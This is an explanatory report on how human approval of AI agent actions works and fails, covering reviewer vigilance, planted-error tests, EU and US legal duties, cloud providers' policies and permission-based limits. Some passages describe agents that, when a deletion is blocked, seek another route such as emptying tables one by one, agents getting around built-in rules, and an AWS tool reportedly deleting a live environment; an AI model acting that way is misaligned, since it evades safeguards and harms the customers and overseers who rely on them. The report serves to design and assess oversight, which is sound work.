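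AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, notes from a conference session, gives three signs that a checkpoint is ready for automation: the agent's outputs consistently exceed a confidence threshold, audit trails and operational metrics show the system performing as expected over a meaningful volume of work, or people's corrections decline as the agent learns from them.

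High confidence scores, an audit trail of successes and a low correction rate can all appear while the agent is still making serious errors. The models in Sánchez's document-search test were just as confident when they were wrong, so high scores wouldn't have meant that review was unnecessary. An audit trail can list an unnoticed error as a success. The correction rate, like the rejection rate, can fall because reviewers miss more errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong throughout the year. In January reviewers catch 80 of them, but by June they are tired and catch only 20. If they refuse no good proposals, the correction rate falls from 8% to 2%. A manager following AWS's advice could conclude that the checkpoint is ready to remove, although the agent hasn't improved.

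An improvement in overall results can also hide a loss of vigilance. In a NASA-funded experiment that Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that prompted them to respond to events. Those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But the aid failed to prompt them for six events, and they missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for the students without the aid.

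Overall accuracy doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Before removing an approval step, a company could have people carefully recheck a random sample of the agent's proposals, including those that reviewers approved. If they find no errors in n cases, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. (If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n.) Finding no errors in 300 refunds supports an error rate below about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports one below about 0.1%. This assumes that the people rechecking don't miss any errors.

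Such a sample may be impossible to collect for rare and dangerous actions. An agent that proposed deleting a database ten times a month would take 25 years to produce 3,000 cases, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. It makes more sense to keep requiring a person's approval for those actions, whatever the metrics show. AWS says in the session notes that where law or policy requires human oversight, the requirement applies regardless of confidence in the model.

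### Measuring what reviewers miss

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant wrong proposals, as airports do with fake weapons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. These companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and measure the share that neither automated monitors nor people find. Because that share reflects both monitors and people, a refund company that wanted to know its reviewers' own detection rate would have to calculate it from only the planted cases that reached them.

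ICO's *Human review* also lists the option of "mystery shopping", in which an organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. None of the AWS or Microsoft guidance on approval records includes such a test.

Planted errors can reveal failures that a survey of attitudes would miss. Skitka's aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the students could recognize as wrong from gauges they knew were always accurate. They followed 3.9 of the six on average, and only one student followed none. Yet the group estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so a survey would have made them look suitably skeptical.

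*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a more recent experiment, planted defects in the work of coding agents. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a participant could run a sensible test with cancelled charges without exposing the defect. Across 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects like this one, participants resolved 27.8% in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Some failed even after producing evidence that could have revealed the problem. The change between rounds is a reason to repeat such tests, because early results may not reflect later performance.

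A company also needs enough planted cases. If reviewers catch 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%, but if they catch 40 of 50, it narrows to about 67% to 89%. The cases should resemble the errors that matter, because reviewers who catch every refund above the order total may still miss an invented damage report. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases.

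In a blind second review, a second reviewer checks a random sample of real cases without seeing the first decision, and a supervisor settles the disagreements. Suppose the second reviewer finds 40 proposals that the supervisor confirms were wrong, and the first reviewer had rejected 24 of them. The first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 24/40, or 60%. This estimate is probably too high, because errors that both reviewers find hard to spot are missing from the 40. Microsoft calls for quarterly sampling of auditable decisions but doesn't say whether the person checking can see the original decision.

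Errors that surface later are the easiest evidence to collect on how well review works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording each defect's severity and whether people found it during review, after review or after the work went into use. The company can then estimate the share of defects that review catches by dividing the number found during review by the number found at any stage. This estimate is again likely to be too high, because it leaves out defects that nobody has found.

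Microsoft uses later errors in a similar way. Adventure Works investigates if it reverses more than 2% of its decisions in any category. But the random reviewer in the example above approved 113 wrong proposals. If the company discovered one in ten of them within its 30-day limit for reversals, it would reverse about 11 of the 1,000 decisions, or 1.1%, and would not investigate.

### The Cigna claim denials

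Sometimes the figures in a log are extreme enough to show, without any planted cases, that reviewers aren't examining the decisions they approve. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the US health insurer Cigna used to compare the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair wasn't on an approved list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. In two months of 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

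The 1.2 seconds comes from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, according to ProPublica's follow-up article. Because doctors signed in batches, it is an average, not the time anyone spent on a particular claim. The number of denials also suggests that reviews were brief. One doctor's scorecard listed 121,000 denials in two months, which would allow less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days. This calculation doesn't use the disputed average, but it does depend on the same internal records.

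Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The four objections it sent after publication didn't address the speed of the reviews. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, filed in court in May 2025, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It argued that doctors could review claims efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on medical evidence.

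Cigna (2023) also objects that PxDx is simple software, not AI, and that the company applies it after treatment to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says elsewhere that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system. These points are relevant to how many patients lost money, but not to how closely doctors examined the remaining 6%. A few seconds is too short for a denial that requires medical judgment, and if a denial requires only comparing two codes, the software has already compared them and the doctor's signature adds little.

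No court had settled the matter by August 2026. The judge had dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but allowed two others to proceed. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence and proposed to finish arguing over class-action status in March 2027.

The case also shows that a reversal rate may reveal little. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of the denials would stand, whether right or wrong. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Under a 30-day limit like the one at Adventure Works, the chance to reverse the decision would have passed long before then.

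### Does accountability make reviewers check more?

An audit record identifies the reviewer, so reviewers might check more carefully if they know that someone may question them later. The few experiments on this only partly support it. Wilkins found, in a thesis, surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with automation.

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had students and commercial pilots perform simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people feel more accountable. The researchers reported that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on performance. Kupfer and colleagues, however, cite another flight simulation in which people responsible for their overall performance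 or accuracy showed less automation bias.

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability in their hiring experiment. They told one group that data protection law made them responsible for checking the dashboard and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A second group was warned that systems like this one make errors, and a third received only basic instructions. The first group reported feeling more responsible but didn't check significantly more than the third. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detail pages, compared with 10.5 for the group told it was responsible and 8.3 for the group with basic instructions.

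Neither message improved the choice of applicants. All three groups chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from responsibility.

Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were accountable only for its outcome. A company could apply this by choosing a few approved refunds each week and asking the reviewer which records they checked. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting errors and telling people when they miss one. This fits Cymek's finding that partners stopped slacking when they expected feedback on their individual performance. Nobody has tested either the weekly checks or the planted errors on reviewers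 of AI agents.

Accountability can also make reviewers' decisions worse. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases, although Cigna says they had no incentive to deny claims. A refund company that measures only speed gives its reviewers a reason to approve without reading, while blaming them only for wrong payments gives them a reason to refuse customers who deserve refunds. Feedback therefore needs to count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and to include cases where the reviewer rightly overruled the agent.

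## Does following the guidance satisfy the law and the providers' own contracts?

AWS writes on its security page that logging each approval with the reviewer's identity and the time produces "an auditable record that satisfies compliance requirements", but it doesn't name the requirements. Microsoft refers more specifically to data protection law, which it says requires meaningful human oversight of automated decisions that significantly affect people. It writes that the workflows at Adventure Works "satisfy this oversight requirement", but adds that a person clicking "approve" is not enough.

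A log can satisfy a duty to keep records, but European law also limits which decisions software may make alone, sets standards for human reviewers and gives rights to the person affected. The company that uses the AI agent has to meet these duties, whichever cloud provider it chooses.

### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest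 the decision.

The EU's highest court interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA ruling (CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023)). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions. The court disagreed because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", and calculating it was itself an automated decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies must comply even if nobody complains.

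The ruling suggests that a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person sign off on decisions. If reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes, the proposal arguably determines the outcome. But the case involved two separate companies, and the court worried that the woman would be left without legal protection because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. That problem doesn't arise when a company reviews its own agent's proposals. The court also didn't say how often a reviewer must disagree for the review to count.

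Many refunds probably fall outside Article 22. Microsoft describes return approvals and refunds as the kind of decision that data protection law targets, but this is doubtful for a payment of $249.99. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, and ending a family's benefits is much closer to these than a refund is.

Where Article 22 does apply, an approval step can miss the decisions that matter most to the person affected. An agent may reject an applicant without calling a tool, and then the gateway has no call to hold for review and no reviewer sees the rejection. AWS's scheme for benefits claims avoids this in supervised mode by sending every denial to a caseworker.

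Timeouts and standing approvals create similar problems because nobody considers the individual case. If the decision significantly affects someone, the company must qualify for one of the three exceptions or bring a human back into the decision.

The EU may still change Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed a proposal to weaken the article, and its *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped that proposal. The member states agreed their position on the wider data protection reform on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The reform now goes to negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

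### The AI Act's new dates

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are part of regulated products listed in Annex I. Others are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits, ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An ordinary refund agent isn't on either list.

The Act divides the duties between a system's "provider", which develops it and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, and its "deployer", which uses it. "Provider" here does not mean "cloud provider". A benefits agency that builds its own agent from AWS parts could be both provider and deployer, and would then have both sets of duties.

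Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2, 2028.

Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model might therefore bring an older system under the Act, if the change counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The same regulation also softened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

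### Logs under the AI Act

*Article 12*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, must name the people who checked a result. AWS and Microsoft recommend recording the reviewer's identity for every approval, which is more than Article 12 requires for most systems.

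Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Microsoft keeps logs of routine decisions for 30 days, and AWS suggests 30 to 90 days for operational logs. Either period would usually be too short for a high-risk system. But AWS also tells customers to match retention to their compliance requirements, so a customer who knows about the six-month minimum can follow its advice and comply.

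*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI make a decision together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out, and a technical log may not reveal either. Microsoft's sample record has this weakness, since its "review duration" doesn't distinguish time spent reading from time spent waiting. Whether Article 12 requires the extra information is still debatable, because the article doesn't apply yet.

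### Competence, authority and time

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
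- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

AWS's decision context helps reviewers interpret the agent's output, and its approval step lets them refuse it. But the context describes the case under review, not the agent's general weaknesses. A company could add these to the card with a line such as "this agent often misreads the return rules for electronics". For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. AWS lets customers choose the number of reviewers, but a customer covered by this rule would need two.

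Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". AWS's security page explains how many reviewers to use and how to reach them, but not what they should know, how they should be trained or whether they can refuse a request without getting into trouble. Microsoft does better. It says reviewers should have real authority to override the agent and be trained on their data protection responsibilities, though that training wouldn't teach them to recognize an invented damage report.

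The most detailed official account of these conditions is *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. *TechDispatch* adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The document offers no legal interpretation, so a company can't treat it as a test of compliance.

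An approval screen can supply the first two of these conditions, but the employer has to create the others. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt program, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Despite these problems, a log of names and times could have looked complete in both programs.

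These case histories show how an employer can undermine a reviewer's formal power to override AI decisions, but not how much better the reviewers would have done with more training or authority. The EDPS also draws on the Commission's discrimination experiment, in which professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the time a reviewer needs, although "necessary support" could include it. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for the particular judgment. Checking that a photograph shows a person driving, for example, is quicker than deciding whether the driver has committed an offense. Microsoft lists adequate review time as a requirement but sets a target only for how soon the reviewer answers. AWS also asks for a response deadline, along with periodic checks for fatigue.

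A company can make this requirement concrete by setting a workload limit. If a careful review takes ten minutes, a reviewer who has seven hours a day for reviews can complete 42. If the system sends that person 120 requests a day, the reviewer has only three and a half minutes for each. An auditor could compare the number of requests each reviewer handled with the limit, without having to guess how closely anyone read them.

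EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's past failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. It also recommends telling reviewers which kind of mistake matters more in their work. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants the company to treat the system as fully automated. A company that followed this advice would add safeguards even where it could argue that a person had technically made the decision.

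The AI Act does little to help companies prove that their oversight works. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticize its lack of provisions on oversight within organizations and on how long oversight should last. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily be applied to oversight requirements. Tests with planted errors would provide better evidence that a reviewer can do the job than a training certificate, which can prove that the reviewer attended a course.

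### The person affected

AWS's security page doesn't cover the rights of the person affected by a decision. Its approval step lets the company refuse an action before it happens, but the person affected needs a way to challenge a decision afterwards. Under the GDPR, people subject to solely automated decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

Microsoft's guidance addresses part of this. When a customer asks why Adventure Works refused a return, the company can use the audit record to name the policy, the factors the agent considered, the reviewer and the reviewer's reasons. But an agent's stated reasoning can be incomplete, so a company that copied it into a letter could unknowingly give the customer a false explanation.

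Human review doesn't remove every duty to explain. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers significant decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems. These can include decisions made by a person. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. Under Article 26, deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or assists in making them.

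It isn't clear when people can start to use Article 86. The article is outside the postponed part of the Act, and most of the remaining rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company that already uses AI for decisions the article would cover would be prudent to prepare explanations now.

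Microsoft's reversal process lets Adventure Works undo a decision within 30 days. An employee flags the decision and gives a reason, and the company then corrects the payment or account. Microsoft doesn't describe how a customer could start this process. Article 22 doesn't set a 30-day limit for contesting a decision, so a company subject to it shouldn't reject a challenge just because its own reversal period has ended. The company would also need to tell people whom to contact, and it should preferably give the challenge to someone who didn't make the original decision.

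### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Companies may make most significant decisions automatically, but face tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior.

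A company that makes a significant decision automatically must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An approval step is therefore necessary less often in the UK than in the EU, but a way to challenge the decision is essential whenever the human involvement isn't meaningful. AWS's security page doesn't mention the need for a way to challenge decisions.

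California sets a stricter standard for health insurers that deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits them from letting AI or other software make these denials. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues can make them, after considering the patient's individual circumstances. A log of the reviewer's name and the time would not satisfy this law if the reviewer lacked that expertise. Signing denials in batches without opening patients' files, as former Cigna employees described, would not satisfy it either.

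### How the advice compares with the duties

The table compares these duties with AWS's security page and Microsoft's audit unit, where the two companies make their compliance claims. Google Cloud's design guide is too brief for a similar comparison.

| Duty or recommendation | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions involve a person unless an exception applies (GDPR) | Partly met: refusals, timeouts and standing approvals can escape review | Partly met: covers exceptions and large refunds, but not clearly refusals |
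| Reviewers can reject the system's output (AI Act, Article 14) | Met | Met |
| Reviewers understand the system's limits and automation bias (Article 14) | Partly met: explains the case, but not the agent's weaknesses | Partly met: looks for rubber-stamping, but doesn't explain the agent's weaknesses |
| Reviewers have competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Not addressed | Partly met: covers authority and data protection training |
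| Reviewers have enough time (EDPS) | Not addressed: sets only a response deadline | Partly met: requires it, but sets no workload limit |
| The company keeps automatic logs for six months (Articles 12 and 26) | Met, if the customer sets the right period | Partly met: keeps routine logs for only 30 days |
| The person affected can get an explanation (GDPR and Article 86) | Not addressed | Partly met: the agent's stated reasons may be incomplete |
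| The person affected can contest an automated decision (GDPR and UK law) | Not addressed | Partly met: staff can reverse decisions, but customers have no stated route |

### What the contracts require

Customers can ignore the design guides, but they agree to the providers' usage policies by using the services. All three policies make the customer responsible for human oversight.

The 2025 version of the AWS Responsible AI Policy applies to "consequential decisions", which include decisions about government benefits, hiring and credit. Customers who use AWS's AI services for these decisions must assess the risks and "implement appropriate human oversight", along with testing and other safeguards. The policy makes customers and their users responsible for the decisions they make with the services. AWS can also ask customers for information about their compliance, which is another reason to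 keep good audit records.

The 2025 wording of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services prohibits customers from using them to make decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if the application may have a consequential effect on matters such as a person's legal or financial position, employment opportunities or human rights.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bars customers from making automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Its examples of these domains include employment, healthcare, finance, housing, insurance and social welfare. Because the policy covers only harmful decisions, it would apply to an automatic denial of benefits but not to an automatic approval.

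None of these terms requires a person to approve each action. "Supervision" and "oversight" could both describe a human-on-the-loop design, and none of the policies specifies how much time or expertise a reviewer needs. In the autonomous mode of AWS's own benefits scheme, for example, the agent has full authority over certain types of case, yet the contract still requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions about government benefits. A customer would have to judge whether monitoring the agent's error rate was enough to meet that requirement.

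A customer can also comply with the contract and still break the law. A human-on-the-loop design might satisfy Google's policy, but a loan refusal may still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR if nobody considers the individual case before the agent refuses the loan. A regulator would hold the company that used the agent responsible, even if that company had relied on a cloud provider's assurance that its records met compliance requirements.

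## Should people approve single actions, or set limits and answer for the results?

The cloud providers' contracts require human oversight, but they don't require a person to approve each action. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in an interview with The Register, a technology news site, that frequent approval is a poor form of oversight. He would instead limit what agents can do and hold the people who deploy them responsible for the results (Lyons, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, 2026).

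### Brandwine's argument

Brandwine points out that people, like AI models, can respond differently to the same request on different days. Companies know how people fail and are comfortable with it, so they treat human review as a gold standard, though it may not be one. He also expects someone who has to approve one agent action after another to do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

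He connects this decline to the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. In his example, a new emergency room worker responds to every alarm at first, stops responding after enough false alarms, and eventually a patient is harmed.

This differs from approval fatigue. A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but a reviewer who has learned from months of safe requests not to bother reading them will be just as careless the next morning. Shorter shifts would therefore help only with fatigue. Planted errors could help with learned carelessness, because reviewers would find out when they had approved something harmful.

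Brandwine offers an analogy and his own experience as evidence, but no measurements. Anthropic's experiment supports the decline he describes. However, its testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so it does not support his view that people start out well.

Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee. Whoever deployed the agent answers for any outage it causes, even through a script they never saw. Amazon wants this to make employees think harder about how they deploy agents. The person's most important decision is then which task and permissions to give the agent before it starts work.

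### Does he contradict AWS's guide?

Despite the headline, Brandwine supports some approval steps. He told Lyons that companies should use them "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", and that they don't work "at high velocity". AWS's Agentic AI Lens similarly lists sending every action to a person as a mistake and recommends approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.

The two do conflict over low-risk writes. On its security page, AWS asks for one reviewer even for minor changes to stored data, so an agent that corrected 300 addresses a day would generate 300 approval requests. Brandwine expects this kind of rapid, repetitive approval to fail. His view fits the reliability page better, where AWS lets low-risk, reversible actions run without review.

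AWS continued to recommend approval after the interview. Its report *Reimagine 2026*, which draws on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations, advises companies to start agents with human approval, give them more autonomy once they prove reliable, and keep the option of taking it away again (Markovic, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, 2026). The report suggests treating this "like probation for a new hire." It also recommends security limits outside the agent, because agents can misinterpret or get around rules built into them. AWS therefore recommends both approval and limits, with approval as the starting point, whereas Brandwine treats approval as the exception.

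*Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake". This doesn't conflict with the guide either, because an approval step holds an action before it begins, while an emergency brake stops one already under way.

### What Google, Microsoft and IBM said

The Next Web wrote that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Brandwine, but two of the three statements it relied on were about something else.

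At an April 2026 press conference on agents that defend against cyberattacks, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, described a move to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans" (quoted in TechRadar). His post *Next '26* (deSouza, 2026) reports that the time between one attacker gaining access to a system and handing it to another fell from eight hours to 22 seconds over three years. That is too little time for any step that requires approval.

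There is also far more work than people could handle. deSouza writes that Google's Triage and Investigation agent processed more than 5 million alerts in a year, and that each would typically take a person 30 minutes. That is 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 people. But this agent investigates alerts, and a customer quoted in the post says it lets staff concentrate on the ones that need human attention. deSouza doesn't argue that agents should also pay refunds or delete data without approval, and Google Cloud's design guide still gives large financial transactions as an example of when to involve a person.

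Lyons presents an essay by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as an argument for learning systems instead of a human check at every step. According to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*, Nadella posted the essay on June 14 and was mainly concerned that companies would lose the value of their expertise to a few dominant AI models. In the passage Lyons quotes, Nadella tells companies to turn their workflows and accumulated judgment into AI systems that improve with use. HRTechChina reproduces the passage at greater length. Nadella doesn't mention approval steps there, and he writes that without human direction "you have compute running in circles". A company could follow his advice and still keep its reviewers, whose decisions would be useful data for such a system.

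IBM comes closest to Brandwine's position. The Next Web reports that IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", or passing legal blame to someone else. But IBM hasn't abandoned approval. In *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, Slocum (2026) writes on IBM's website that companies should be able to identify who owns a process and who, "if required, provided runtime consent", meaning approval given while the agent is working. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, goes further on decisions about employees. In CEOInterviews' *Nickle Lamoreaux on AI governance*, she says that AI is "never a decision maker" and that the employee's manager is always in the loop.

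### Limits that work without a reviewer

Brandwine's approach depends on controls that still work when nobody is watching. The most important is a narrow set of permissions. The Next Web describes three layers at Amazon, which could work like this for a refund agent:

1. A fixed rule prohibits destructive actions, such as deleting a production database (one that customers depend on), for every agent.
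2. A maximum set of privileges lets this agent read orders and issue refunds, but nothing else.
3. A temporary policy for the current task lets it refund only order 45123, up to 249.99 dollars.

An action runs only if all three layers allow it. At Amazon, the system generates the third layer from the task and the user's intent. That makes sense for a software engineer's agent, but the user of a refund agent is a customer who wants money, so a company would do better to take the order number and the maximum amount from its own database.

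Permissions also have to cover every route to the same harm. Brandwine describes agents that, even without an attacker, become fixated on a destructive plan, such as upgrading a database by deleting and recreating it. If the system blocks the deletion, the agent looks for another way and might empty the tables one by one. Brandwine says that explaining to the agent why an action is forbidden has produced "dramatically better results", though he gives no figures. The model may still ignore the explanation, so the company needs the permissions as well.

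Limits can put a ceiling on losses, which approval can't do. For a refund agent with a limit on each payment and on the number of payments:

largest loss = limit per refund × refunds allowed per day × days until someone notices

If an agent can issue at most 40 refunds a day, each up to 200 dollars, and misuse goes unnoticed for three days, the company can lose at most 24,000 dollars. This holds even if an attacker has full control of the agent, provided the attacker can't reset the count, for example by starting a new session. Under approval alone, if reviewers catch half of fraudulent refunds, a criminal who submits twice as many receives twice as much. But limits also stop legitimate work. If a faulty product led to 300 valid refund requests in one day, 260 would have to wait.

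Giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to set narrow permissions, though the identity alone doesn't stop any action. If an agent borrows an employee's account, it can do whatever the employee can, and the log may not show which of them acted. With its own account, the agent can have fewer rights, and the company can block it without locking out the employee. Google Cloud sells a similar feature, Agent Identity, which deSouza says gives agents unique identities with "scoped human delegation".

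An isolated test environment is a copy of a system with no connection to the live one. A coding agent can delete the copy without affecting customers, and the company moves the agent's changes to the live system only after they pass tests. This works well for software, where tests can often show whether a change is safe. It is less useful for deciding whether to grant a refund exception, because a test can confirm that the payment system works but not that the customer deserves the money.

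Undoing an action limits the damage it causes. A database can keep old versions of its records, and a company can try to recover a refund. But undoing only helps if someone notices the error in time, and it can't retrieve a leaked document or restore the hours customers lost to an outage. For payments, a delay may work better. If the agent schedules each refund for the following day, the company can cancel a suspicious one before the money leaves.

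Automated approval, such as Microsoft's AI approvals in Copilot Studio, keeps the approval step but replaces the person with software. Software doesn't tire, and Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did.

| Control | Example of what it can stop | Example of what it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A refund agent deletes the order database | The agent pays an unjustified refund below its limit |
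| Separate agent identity | Nothing directly, but the company can suspend one agent | A harmful action within that agent's rights |
| Isolated test environment | A faulty change breaks the live service during development | A fault that appears only under real customer traffic |
| Undo | A wrong address stays in the database | A confidential email reaches an outsider |
| Automated approver | An expense claim exceeds the policy limit | A convincing forged receipt passes the check |

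### The disruption at AWS

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS's own AI tools had contributed to at least two outages. According to a summary of the report by The Decoder, a technology news site, engineers in mid-December let Kiro, AWS's software development tool, change a system used by customers. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

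Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Its published reply called the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and didn't address the report that Kiro had deleted the environment. The reported length and the deletion therefore rest on the newspaper's sources.

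The second incident is less certain. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that it involved another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first replied that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. Both replies could be accurate if the incident affected a system outside AWS.

Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, according to The Decoder. The published accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion itself. If the engineer did, human approval failed to prevent the outage, much as Brandwine would predict. If not, someone had given Kiro permission to act without asking. Either way, a rule against deleting the live environment would have prevented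 the damage.

The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. It reports that the engineers in the two incidents didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. The December case therefore had gaps in both limits and approval, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

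Amazon said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, because the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. Any employee with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but an experienced engineer might have looked for a less drastic repair. Brandwine himself points out that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail and agents don't, which suggests that permissions safe for an employee may be too broad for an agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison.

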